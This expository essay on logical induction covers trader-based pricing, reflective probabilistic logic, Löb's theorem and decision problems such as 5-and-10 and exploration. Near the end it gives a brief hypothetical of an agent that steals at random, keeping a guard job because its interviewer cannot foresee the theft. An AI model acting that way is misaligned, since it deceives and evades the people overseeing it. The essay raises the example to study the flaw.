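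The program that meets these conditions approximates the variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs and accepts or rejects their whole output. At stage n it draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. Let w be a program that quickly prints a list of theorems. If k is large enough, w appears among the first k draws with probability as close to 1 as we like. After enough stages, the search has found the contradictions among these k draws, so no program accepted before w conflicts with its theorems. From then on the procedure accepts w's output, which includes the nth theorem by stage n, perhaps long before anyone could find its proof.

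### Two solutions that did not fit together

Inductive coherence does not guarantee a probability of 10 per cent for "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". It requires the probabilities of the ten possible values of this digit to add up to about 1, but they also do so if 7 has probability 1 and the others have 0. The reference-class algorithm does count frequencies, but it estimates each sentence separately, so its probability for a sentence may be inconsistent with its probabilities for that sentence's consequences.

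In April 2016, MIRI described these as two subproblems with separate solutions that were "quite difficult to reconcile". One solution came from work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences. The other came from online machine learning, in which a forecaster makes a stream of predictions and learns the results later. MIRI's newest method of the second kind had to handle results that could arrive after any delay. It scored forecasters only on predictions that were sparse and independent of one another.

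The two approaches treat errors differently. A program that prints "not a 7" for every digit of π is right nine times out of ten, which makes it useful to an approach that counts frequencies. The variant of Demski's prior discards the program's whole list after finding the first 7.

### A market in sentences

Later that year, Garrabrant and colleagues found a single condition that covers both subproblems. It requires that no efficient betting method can keep profiting from a reasoner forever. If the reasoner's probabilities are wrong about a frequency, someone can profit by betting on the whole class. If they violate a logical relation, someone can profit by buying one sentence and selling another.

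The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that prints a finite list of theorems each day and never removes any. On day n, the standard example lists every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a deductive process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database.

Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which serves as her probability for it that day. As with the tickets in the betting argument for coherence, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and she has to buy and sell shares at her own prices.

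A trader is a program that writes an order for each day n, in time bounded by a fixed power of n. The order consists of formulas that use the prices up to and including that day's to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. One such trader compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs $0.40 and not-not-φ costs $0.55, it buys 0.15 of a share in φ and sells 0.15 of a share in not-not-φ. It makes 2.25 cents whether or not φ is true, because the two payouts cancel.

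The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices cannot cause a jump in the order. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and otherwise sells one has no price at which it stops trading. With a continuous formula, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. This requirement is especially important for sentences about the market's own prices.

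### When does a trader exploit the market?

Some shares never pay out because no proof settles the sentence. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if truth tables reveal no conflict within it or with the theorems listed so far. These worlds resemble Hacking's personal possibilities, except that the listed theorems and truth tables determine which ones remain. A trader's worth in a world is its cash, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each share it has sold in such a sentence.

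Suppose a share in "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and a share in its negation costs 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each for $5. If PA proves neither sentence, no proof will ever show which ten shares pay. But in every plausible world exactly ten of the twenty are worth $1, so the trader makes $5 whichever sentence is true.

A trader exploits the market if its worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. A sequence of computable prices that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

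A simple violation is a market where the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, even though the theorem enters the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and could lose all of it because the list does not yet rule out that the sentence is false. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by n times 50 cents, which grows without limit, while its possible losses never exceed $4.50.

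This is a weaker demand than avoiding every Dutch book. Suppose a trader with Cole's factors written into its program sells one share in "2^67 − 1 is prime" each day. Until a refutation enters the list, the trader could still lose in some plausible worlds, but after that its possible losses stop growing. The criterion requires its total income from these sales to be finite, so the price has to fall to 0. The criterion allows the reasoner to have started at 5 cents. Unlike Pettigrew's rule, it also does not require the prices on any particular day to be a weighted average of truth values in the plausible worlds.

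Restricting the traders to polynomial time is partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit would make the market less intelligent but faster to run.

### How to find the prices

The main theorem is that for every deductive process, a program can compute prices that satisfy the criterion. This program begins by listing the traders. No algorithm can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so it lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and treats each pair as a trader. To get a trader's order for day n, it runs the program in that pair for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If no valid order has appeared by then, the trader does nothing that day. The list therefore contains all the efficient traders and no others.

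Next the program caps the traders' losses, because some traders take ever larger risks. One might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 and 1,000, so the amount it could lose keeps growing. For each whole number b, the program makes a version of each trader that can never be more than $b down in any plausible world. If a version has $3 left in some plausible world, and today's order could lose $6 there, the program halves the whole order. If the money has run out in some plausible world, the version stops trading for good. Only finitely many sentences have been traded by any given day, so the program can check all the relevant cases. If a trader never risks as much as $b, its $b version trades exactly as the original does.

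The program then combines these versions into one trader. The version of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The combined trader can never lose more than $2, because the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. If some efficient trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded, so one of its versions has a budget large enough never to restrict it. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on everything else, so it exploits the market too. The program therefore only needs to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

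For a single sentence, such a price is easy to find. Let the combined trader's order be 0.6 − 2p shares at price p. It buys below 0.3, sells above 0.3, and does nothing at 0.3, so 0.3 is the right price. With many sentences, the order for each one may depend on the prices of all the others. The proof uses a rule for adjusting prices:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

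Adding shares to dollars has no economic meaning, but the rule turns every list of prices into another list of prices, and it is continuous because the orders are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that such a rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, there are three possibilities for each sentence:

- The combined trader orders nothing.
- It buys, and the price is 1, since the rule would otherwise have raised it. It pays $1 for a share worth at most $1.
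- It sells, and the price is 0, since the rule would otherwise have lowered it. It gets nothing for a share that may cost it $1.

None of these can bring a profit in any world. The market can therefore set the price without knowing which sentences are true.

The unchanged prices may not be fractions, so a program cannot always write them down. By continuity, the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every world if the prices used are fractions close enough to the unchanged ones. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that works. The trader's gains over all days then total less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

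The same inequalities limit what any single trader can gain. If the version of trader k with budget b is ahead by G dollars, the combined trader is ahead by at least 2^(−k−b) · G − 2. This is less than 1, so

G < 3 · 2^(k+b).

For the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $10, the limit is about $4 × 10³³. So the proof does not rule out prices that a simple trader early on the list could profit from for longer than the age of the universe. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They do not give a specific running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

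### Trading in the digits of π

Let the nth sentence be "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". The nth digit itself would be too easy, because a trader has time to compute it on day n. Assume that one in ten of these sentences is true, and that no efficient trader can pick out a group in which the proportion differs. Suppose the market prices the nth sentence at 0.05 on day n. A buyer gains 95 cents one time in ten and loses 5 cents nine times in ten, so its average gain per share is

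0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.05.

An average gain is not enough to exploit the market, because the buyer must also limit its losses. If it bought a share every day, it would pile up shares in digits that nobody had computed yet, and in some plausible worlds all of them would be worthless. Let it instead start with $1, spend 5 per cent of its money on one sentence, and wait until the deductive process settles that sentence before buying again. With W dollars it buys W shares. Its money is then multiplied by 1.95 if the digit is a 7 and by 0.95 if it is not. Ten purchases with one success multiply it by

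1.95 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 1.23.

A hundred purchases, ten of them successful, multiply the buyer's money by almost 8. The buyer can never lose more than its first dollar, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. The price therefore cannot stay at 0.05. At 0.15, a seller gains an average of 5 cents a share in the same way, and only prices near 0.10 give neither trader a profit.

This buyer must wait a very long time for its sentences to be settled. If proving the value of a digit takes about as many characters as the digit's position, the sentence it buys on day 5 is settled around day 100,000, and the next one around day 10^100,000. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they designed the traders in their proof sketches to make the proofs easier, and that cleverer traders would profit sooner.

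The rule for setting prices contains no information about π, so the market has to learn the frequency from the traders' successes and failures. Suppose only two traders, both programs, deal in these sentences. At price p, the first orders 100 × (0.05 − p) shares and the second orders 100 × (0.10 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.075, where the first sells 2.5 shares to the second. One share in ten pays out $1, so the first trader loses an average of 6.25 cents on each sentence. If each sentence is settled before the next trade, a budget of $10 lasts for about 160 sentences. As the first trader's money runs out, it shrinks its orders, and the price moves to 0.10. This kind of market resembles an earlier learning method by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock. Garrabrant and colleagues extend that method from ordinary events to every sentence of a formal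 language.

Traders can also profit from prices that violate logic. Suppose a share in each of the ten possible values of a distant digit costs 12 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20. Once the list of theorems implies that the digit has exactly one value, the trader owes $1 in every plausible world, so it has made 20 cents whatever the digit is. The ten prices must therefore come to add up to about $1, as inductive coherence requires. Garrabrant and colleagues show that every logical inductor is inductively coherent.

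## What can a reasoner believe about its own probabilities?

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, and arithmetic can describe what a program does. "The price of Goldbach's conjecture on day 100 is below 50 cents" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and the inductor has to price it too. Some sentences of this kind are about their own price, and because of them no coherent reasoner can know its own probabilities exactly.

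### How a sentence can be about itself

Gödel's method for building such sentences gives every formula a code number. Let B be any property of sentences that the language can express, such as "has a probability below 1/2".

1. Let D(x) be the formula "writing the numeral x into formula number x produces a sentence with property B".
2. D(x) is a formula too, so it has a code number, d.
3. Let G be D(d), the result of writing d into D.

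G states that substituting d into formula number d produces a sentence with property B. Formula number d is D, so the sentence produced is G. These steps are mechanical, and PA proves that G is equivalent to "G has property B".

If a formula of arithmetic defines the reasoner's probabilities, B can use that formula. Otherwise, we can add a symbol P for the probabilities to the language, and the reasoner must then also assign probabilities to sentences that contain P.

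### Why exact self-knowledge is inconsistent

Suppose that a coherent reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) is below 1, the reasoner is certain of "P(H) < 1" and therefore of H, so P(H) = 1. If P(H) is 1, the reasoner is certain of H and therefore of "P(H) < 1", so by the other half of the principle P(H) is below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

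A much weaker requirement is that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. This corresponds to Hintikka's 1962 proposal that someone who knows something also knows that she knows it. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb and two colleagues, proves that adding this requirement to even a minimal set of axioms makes them inconsistent. The axioms include a rule that whatever they prove has probability 1.

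1. H implies that H is not certain. The axioms prove this, so it has probability 1. Hence if "H is certain" has probability 1, so does not-H.
2. Suppose that H is certain. By the new principle, "H is certain" has probability 1, so by step 1 not-H has probability 1 as well. H and not-H cannot both be certain, so H is not certain.
3. This is what H states. The axioms have now proved H, so H is certain, which contradicts step 2.

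The contradiction arises when the principle is itself an axiom, because the reasoner must then be certain of its consequences. The proof does not rule out a model of the original axioms in which the principle holds for every sentence.

### Self-knowledge with a small tolerance

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduced a proposal by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Its starting point is Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. One usual response is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false. The four authors object that a language of the second kind cannot express which of its sentences are undefined, and that many ordinary sentences may be among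 them. They keep every sentence either true or false, and let the reasoner know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. Their reflection principle is one half of the principle that failed:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, compares this to programmers not relying on two rounded decimals being exactly equal.

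A reasoner cannot satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every claim about P, because coherence prevents "P(φ) < 0.4" and "P(φ) > 0.6" from both having probability 1. Coherence also gives a weak form of the missing half. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then that statement is true. Otherwise the reasoner would be certain that P(φ) lay outside that range.

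Now let G be "P(G) < 1/2".

- If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so of G. Then P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so of not-G. Then P(G) would be 0.

So P(G) is exactly 1/2, and G is false. This is consistent because the reasoner can be certain only that P(G) lies in each interval around 1/2. It gives probability 1/2 to P(G) being slightly below 1/2 and probability 1/2 to P(G) being 1/2 or slightly above, where "slightly" means by less than any positive ordinary fraction. Such small differences exist in a nonstandard model because it contains a number N larger than every ordinary number, so 1/N is smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on but is not 0.

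The sentence H, defined as "P(H) < 1", leads to a stranger result. If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1, a contradiction. So P(H) must be 1. The reasoner is therefore certain that P(H) is below 1, which is false. It is also certain that P(H) is above 0.99, above 0.9999 and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive margin.

The error also means that a reflective reasoner violates the Gaifman condition. The reasoner gives probability 1 to each sentence "P(H) > 1 − 1/n", for n = 1, 2, 3, …. If its theory is set theory, the theory proves that every number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. Since the reasoner is certain that P(H) is below 1, it gives probability 0 to the universal claim "for every n, P(H) > 1 − 1/n".

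### Why a reflective assignment exists

The existence proof has to show that some assignment describes itself correctly. Let T be the reasoner's theory, and suppose that its axioms do not mention P. For any coherent assignment Q over T, let R(Q) be the set of all sentences "a < P(φ) < b" for which a < Q(φ) < b. Let f(Q) be the set of coherent assignments over T that give probability 1 to every sentence in R(Q). An assignment Q satisfies the reflection principle exactly when Q belongs to f(Q).

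Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees such an assignment if four conditions hold:

1. *The space of assignments is compact and convex.* Every infinite sequence of coherent assignments has a subsequence that converges on every sentence, and an average of coherent assignments is coherent.
2. *Each f(Q) is non-empty.* Any finite part of R(Q) is consistent with T, because we can choose suitable fractions as the values of P. By compactness, T and the whole list have a common completion, and giving it all the weight produces a member of f(Q).
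3. *Each f(Q) is convex.* If two assignments are certain of everything in R(Q), so is their average.
4. *Membership survives limits.* Suppose that assignments Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that members of f(Q₁), f(Q₂), … converge to S. If a < Q(φ) < b, then eventually a < Qₖ(φ) < b too, so the members are eventually certain of "a < P(φ) < b". Hence S is also certain of it and belongs to f(Q).

The last step needs the strict inequalities. If the principle also covered "P(φ) = 1/2", the values Qₖ(φ) could approach 1/2 without reaching it, and nothing would follow about S.

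For the sentence G alone, the matching sends every value below 1/2 to 1, every value above 1/2 to 0, and 1/2 itself to the whole range from 0 to 1. So 1/2 is the only value that belongs to the set it is matched with.

The theorem gives no method for finding the assignment. Applying f repeatedly to a first guess for G would produce values that alternate between 1 and 0. If T includes PA, no program can compute the assignment, because no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

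*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later described a reflective assignment that a program can approach in the limit. Its author and Sam Eisenstat define it by a formula in T's own language, with no new symbol, and the second step of the proof becomes harder. If T proved something specific about the values that the formula defines, it might contradict some list R(Q). They prevent this with a definition in two parts:

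- Search for a proof in T that rules out some finite description of the assignment's behaviour. If the search finds one, behave in exactly that way.
- If there is no such proof, approximate a reflective assignment.

A successful search would make T inconsistent, since T could verify the behaviour it had ruled out. So if T is consistent, the second part applies. However, T can prove very little about the assignment, which makes the assignment less useful to an agent that wants to reason about its own beliefs. A commenter considered this acceptable as long as the reasoner can observe its own probabilities and condition on them.

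### A reflective reasoner denies that it is reflective

A reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle can't know that it does. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* reports that a contradiction follows if the reasoner is certain of the principle in its general form. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the reasoner can't even assign positive probability to being both coherent and reflective.

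The sentence H shows why. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent over T and satisfies the reflection principle". The earlier argument about H also works within T, so T proves that R implies both P(H) = 1 and not-H. But the reasoner is certain of H, so P(R) ≤ P(not-H) = 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that R is false, although R is true.

Small errors about one's own probabilities can also lead to large errors about what will happen. Suppose that someone in an infinite series of agents must press a button, and it doesn't matter who. All the agents use the same reflective assignment P. Let Bᵢ be "some agent after agent i presses the button". To avoid unnecessary work, agent i presses only if P(Bᵢ) is below 0.99. It seems that somebody will press it, but nobody does:

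1. Suppose that P(Bᵢ) is below 0.99 for some i. Bᵢ₊₁ implies Bᵢ, so P(Bᵢ₊₁) is below 0.99 as well.
2. By the reflection principle, the assignment is certain that P(Bᵢ₊₁) is below 0.99, and so that agent i + 1 presses the button.
3. Then P(Bᵢ) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

So P(Bᵢ) is at least 0.99 for every i, and no agent ever presses the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the same failure for agents that consult a reflective oracle, a related device for answering questions about other agents' behaviour, and notes that Christiano's logic fails too. I think this is a more serious objection than the one about H. An error too small to measure may not matter, but here every agent assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to an event that never happens.

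A workshop note by Eliezer Yudkowsky presents a corresponding result about proofs, due to Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so each proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

Philosophers have proposed other restrictions. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts a construction that Saul Kripke devised for truth. The construction settles sentences in stages, and some self-referential sentences never get an exact probability. We may be able to conclude only that the probability of such a sentence is somewhere from 0 to 1 inclusive. Campbell-Moore also argues for stating introspection with a truth predicate, roughly as "if it is true that φ has at least probability r, then it is certain that this is true",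 which makes it consistent. Christiano's approach gives every sentence a single probability, which a bettor needs, but gives up exact self-knowledge.

### What a logical inductor learns about its own prices

A logical inductor can compute its own probabilities, so sentences about them are ordinary claims about a program. For example, when n is large, the inductor on day n assigns a probability of about 0.10 to "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "today's probability for that sentence is between 0.05 and 0.15" tends to 1, and the probability it assigns to "today's probability for that sentence is above 0.15" tends to 0.

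Their general theorem covers any list of sentences that is quick to write, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that may change from day to day. Choose any tolerances δₙ that shrink to 0 and are quick to compute. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on day n:

- If the price of φₙ is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

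The theorem guarantees nothing when a price is near a bound. Elsewhere, a trader can use today's prices in its formulas, so it can recognise a wrong claim about them and bet against it. The deductive process later computes the price, which settles the bet.

For the self-referential case, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price on day n is 0.6, χₙ is true, and a buyer will eventually get $1 for 60 cents. If the price is 0.9, χₙ is false, and a seller keeps the 90 cents. Neither kind of mistake can go on forever, so the price of χₙ on day n tends to 0.8. The traders' formulas are continuous, so there is a price at which buying and selling balance.

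The actual price is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can predict which side it is on. Traders would buy if the sentences looked true more than 80 per cent of the time and sell if they looked true less often. The proportion of true sentences among the first n keeps returning close to 0.8. After day n, someone can compute that day's price precisely enough to see whether χₙ was true, and the price of χₙ then moves to 1 or 0. Uncertainty doesn't end this way for Christiano's reasoner.

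None of these results guarantees anything about a particular day. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from a single bad day.

### Trust in later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value to compare today's beliefs with later ones. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n". Suppose that on day 10 the market is certain that X is 0.35. The first four sentences cost $1 each and the other six cost nothing, so the expectation is 0.4. The rounding error shrinks as n grows.

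Let f(n) be a day later than day n, such as day 2ⁿ. The price of φₙ on day n comes to equal that day's expectation of its price on day f(n). Suppose today's price is 0.40 and the expected later price is 0.60. A trader can buy φₙ for 40 cents and sell for 60 cents a claim that pays the price of φₙ on day f(n). When that day comes, the trader sells φₙ, uses the proceeds to pay the claim, and keeps the 20-cent difference. A logical inductor therefore doesn't keep expecting its prices to rise or fall.

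Trust is a stronger condition. Roughly, it requires that

P now(φ, given that P later(φ) is above p) is at least p.

Suppose that the market prices φ at 0.30 today and gives a 20 per cent chance that φ's later price will be clearly above 0.95. Trust then requires the price of "φ is true and its later price is clearly above 0.95" to be at least 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. By today's prices, φ is unlikely overall, but at least 95 per cent likely if its later price is clearly above 0.95.

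The exact theorem replaces "above p" by a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it exceeds p by a small margin δₙ or more, and rises steadily in between. The theorem states that

the expectation of (w if φₙ is true, otherwise 0) ≥ p × the expectation of w,

with an error that tends to 0 as n grows.

### Löb's theorem and why this trust avoids it

A much simpler kind of trust is impossible in formal proof. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves this for a particular φ, then it already proves φ. The proof uses a sentence C equivalent to "if PA proves C, then φ".

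1. Suppose that PA proves C. Then it proves "if PA proves C, then φ". It also proves "PA proves C", because it can check the proof. So PA proves φ.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself. By assumption, it also proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". Putting these together, it proves "if PA proves C, then φ".
3. That is C. PA has now proved C, so it proves "PA proves C", and therefore φ.

Gödel's result about the consistency of PA is the case where φ is "0 = 1". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains that one can add statements of PA's soundness, called reflection principles, as axioms. But Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged theory too. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes opposite failures in a model based on formal logic. Some agents can put off an important task forever,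 while others cannot justify even an obviously safe change to their own program.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence "PA proves this sentence". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a similar result for "this sentence is probably true". The reflection principle alone does not determine the probability of such a sentence. Let K be the sentence "P(K) > 1/2". P(K) can be 1, with the reasoner certain that P(K) is above 1/2 and therefore certain of K. It can be 0, with the reasoner certain that P(K) is not above 1/2 and therefore that K is false. It can also be 1/2, with the reasoner unsure whether P(K) is slightly above 1/2.

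A logical inductor does not have to prove that its later beliefs are right, because trust is a relation between its prices, and those prices can stay below certainty. This would not prevent a contradiction if the theorem used a sharp threshold. If we replace "PA proves C" in Löb's sentence with "the price of C on day f(n) is above 0.9" and let φ be "0 = 1", then C states that its later price will not be above 0.9. C is false if that price is above 0.9, so trust with a sharp threshold would require the market to give this case a probability close to 0. The market would then be nearly certain of C today and expect to be nearly certain of it later. But that would put the later price above 0.9, which is the case the market considers very unlikely.

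The weight w removes this contradiction. The later price of C is so close to 0.9 that w is close to 0 even when the price is above 0.9. The expectation of w is therefore close to 0, and the theorem requires almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example with a threshold of 0.5. The market assigns such a sentence a very low probability given that its later price is exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 given that its later price is extremely close to 0.5.

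A logical inductor over PA also comes to believe that PA has no contradictions within a given proof length. If PA is consistent and g is any computable function, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof in PA with at most g(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" tends to $1. Each of these sentences is a theorem, because a long enough computation could check every proof up to that length. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it was refuted would do as well here, but a logical inductor also learns to reject the theories on any quickly computable list of inconsistent theories, even if their shortest contradictions are too long to find by then. Its price for the unlimited claim "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

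## How would an agent use these probabilities to choose its own actions?

The reasoners described so far assign probabilities but don't act on them. For some decisions, a probability is all an agent needs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between 60 cents for certain and a ticket that pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which it can't do. An agent that gives the digit an even chance of being 1 values the ticket at 50 cents and takes the 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues want such an agent to use only as much computation on a question as it needs to identify the right decision. Choosing is harder when the uncertain sentence is about what the agent itself will do.

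### Taking the 5

Suppose that the agent is a deterministic program, A, and that another program, U, runs A and calculates how much money A gets. A's action is then a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. A can refer to its own code by Gödel's method, so it can try to prove sentences such as "if A takes the $5, U outputs 5", or give them probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that comparing options this way is difficult, because A will take exactly one action and so has to ask what would happen if a deterministic program did something that it doesn't do.

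The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. U is 5 if A takes the 5, and 10 if A takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the agent this program:

1. Search, up to some limit, for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes the 5, U is x, and if A takes the 10, U is y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
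2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the limit is high enough, the program takes the 5, even though it looks safe. Let S be the sentence "if A takes the 5, U is 5, and if A takes the 10, U is 0".

- Suppose that S has a proof within the limit. Then the search succeeds, and A takes the 5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because A does not take the 10, and in logic "if p then q" is true whenever p is false.
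- So if S has a proof within the limit, S is true. PA can prove this by going through the same reasoning.
- By Löb's theorem, in a form that allows for the limit, PA then proves S. The search finds a proof, and A takes the 5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but the second half of S is true only because the agent never takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time doesn't help, because a longer search still finds the proof.

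The program takes the 10 by default and takes the 5 only after finding a proof. An agent that searched short proofs first, and took the bill supported by the first proof it found, would take the 10 here, because "if A takes the 10, U is 10" is very easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when U becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find a spurious proof first. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help either. If it is 95 per cent sure that it faces this problem, the same proof can still mislead it about that case.

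### Looking for the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches in a different order. It first looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second best, and so on, and it acts on the first proof it finds. With the two bills, it first looks for a proof of "if A takes the 5, U is 10". Together with PA's proof that U is 5 if A takes the 5, such a proof would imply that A does not take the 5. But A would take the 5 on finding it, so PA would have proved something false. If PA's theorems are true, there is no such proof. The agent does find a proof of "if A takes the 10, U is 10", so it takes the 10.

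This agent needs to know whether a proof exists, which no program can determine in general. It also considers only what it can prove, so it cannot act on a good chance of a good outcome. Being a perfect predictor can hurt it too. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The person knows that the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

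### Expected value given an action

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences can compare expected values instead of searching for proofs. For each action, it calculates how much money it expects given that it takes that action. If it is 60 per cent sure that it will take the $10 and knows the rules of U, it expects $5 given that it takes the $5 and $10 given that it takes the $10, so it takes the $10.

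Now suppose that it is almost certain that it will take the 5:

| | U is 0 | U is 5 | U is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the 5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| A takes the 10 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.0004 |

Given that it takes the 5, it expects $5. Given that it takes the 10, it expects

(0.0004 × 10) / 0.001 = $4.

So it takes the 5, as it predicted. Its only mistake was to give a probability of 0.0006 to an impossible combination, but dividing by 0.001 makes it a thousand times larger. A coherent reasoner over PA would not make this mistake, but it would give "A takes the 10" a probability of exactly 0, so its expected value given that action would be 0/0, which is undefined.

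A logical inductor may not correct the error with experience. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the two bills every day and compares them using that day's prices. Its choices may not settle on the 10. If the agent keeps taking the 5, the prices of "A takes the 10 and gets nothing" and "A takes the 10" both tend to 0, as they should. But the inductor can satisfy its criterion without the ratio of the first price to the second tending to 0.

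The traders can combine shares into a contract that pays whatever the agent gets if it takes the $10, and is void, with the price refunded, if it doesn't. Suppose a pessimistic trader offers these contracts for $4. At that price, the agent values taking the $10 at only $4, so it takes the $5 and every contract is void. The pessimist therefore loses nothing. A trader who knows the contract should be worth $10 can buy as many as it likes, but it never collects the $6 profit on any of them, so it never becomes rich enough to push up the price.

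A commenter on Garrabrant's post blames the approximation for this trouble, since an agent able to tell whether a proof exists does not have it. But accurate conditional probabilities can mislead an agent too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The robot correctly infers that if it goes right, it has probably been damaged, with many other bad consequences. But going left for that reason would be a mistake, since the right path itself may be perfectly good.

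### Exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each action now and then. Suppose on one day in a hundred, chosen at random, it takes the bill it considers worse. The pessimist now loses $6 on each contract for those days. It eventually runs out of money, the price of the contract rises to $10, and the agent takes the $10 bill on ordinary days. The agent still takes the $5 bill on one day in a hundred, so it averages $9.95 a day.

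The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, the market could price the days when it doesn't explore separately, and the pessimist would sell contracts only for those days. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

They also give an example where exploration misleads the agent. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. She won't hire an agent that has a policy of stealing, but she may overlook a small chance of a random theft, or be unable to predict it. When the agent explores by stealing, it keeps both the job and what it stole. If it concludes that stealing is worthwhile and adopts a policy of stealing, nobody will hire it. Exploration shows the agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly, but others may respond differently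 to actions they can foresee. Another problem is that an agent that has to try every action must sometimes try disastrous ones.

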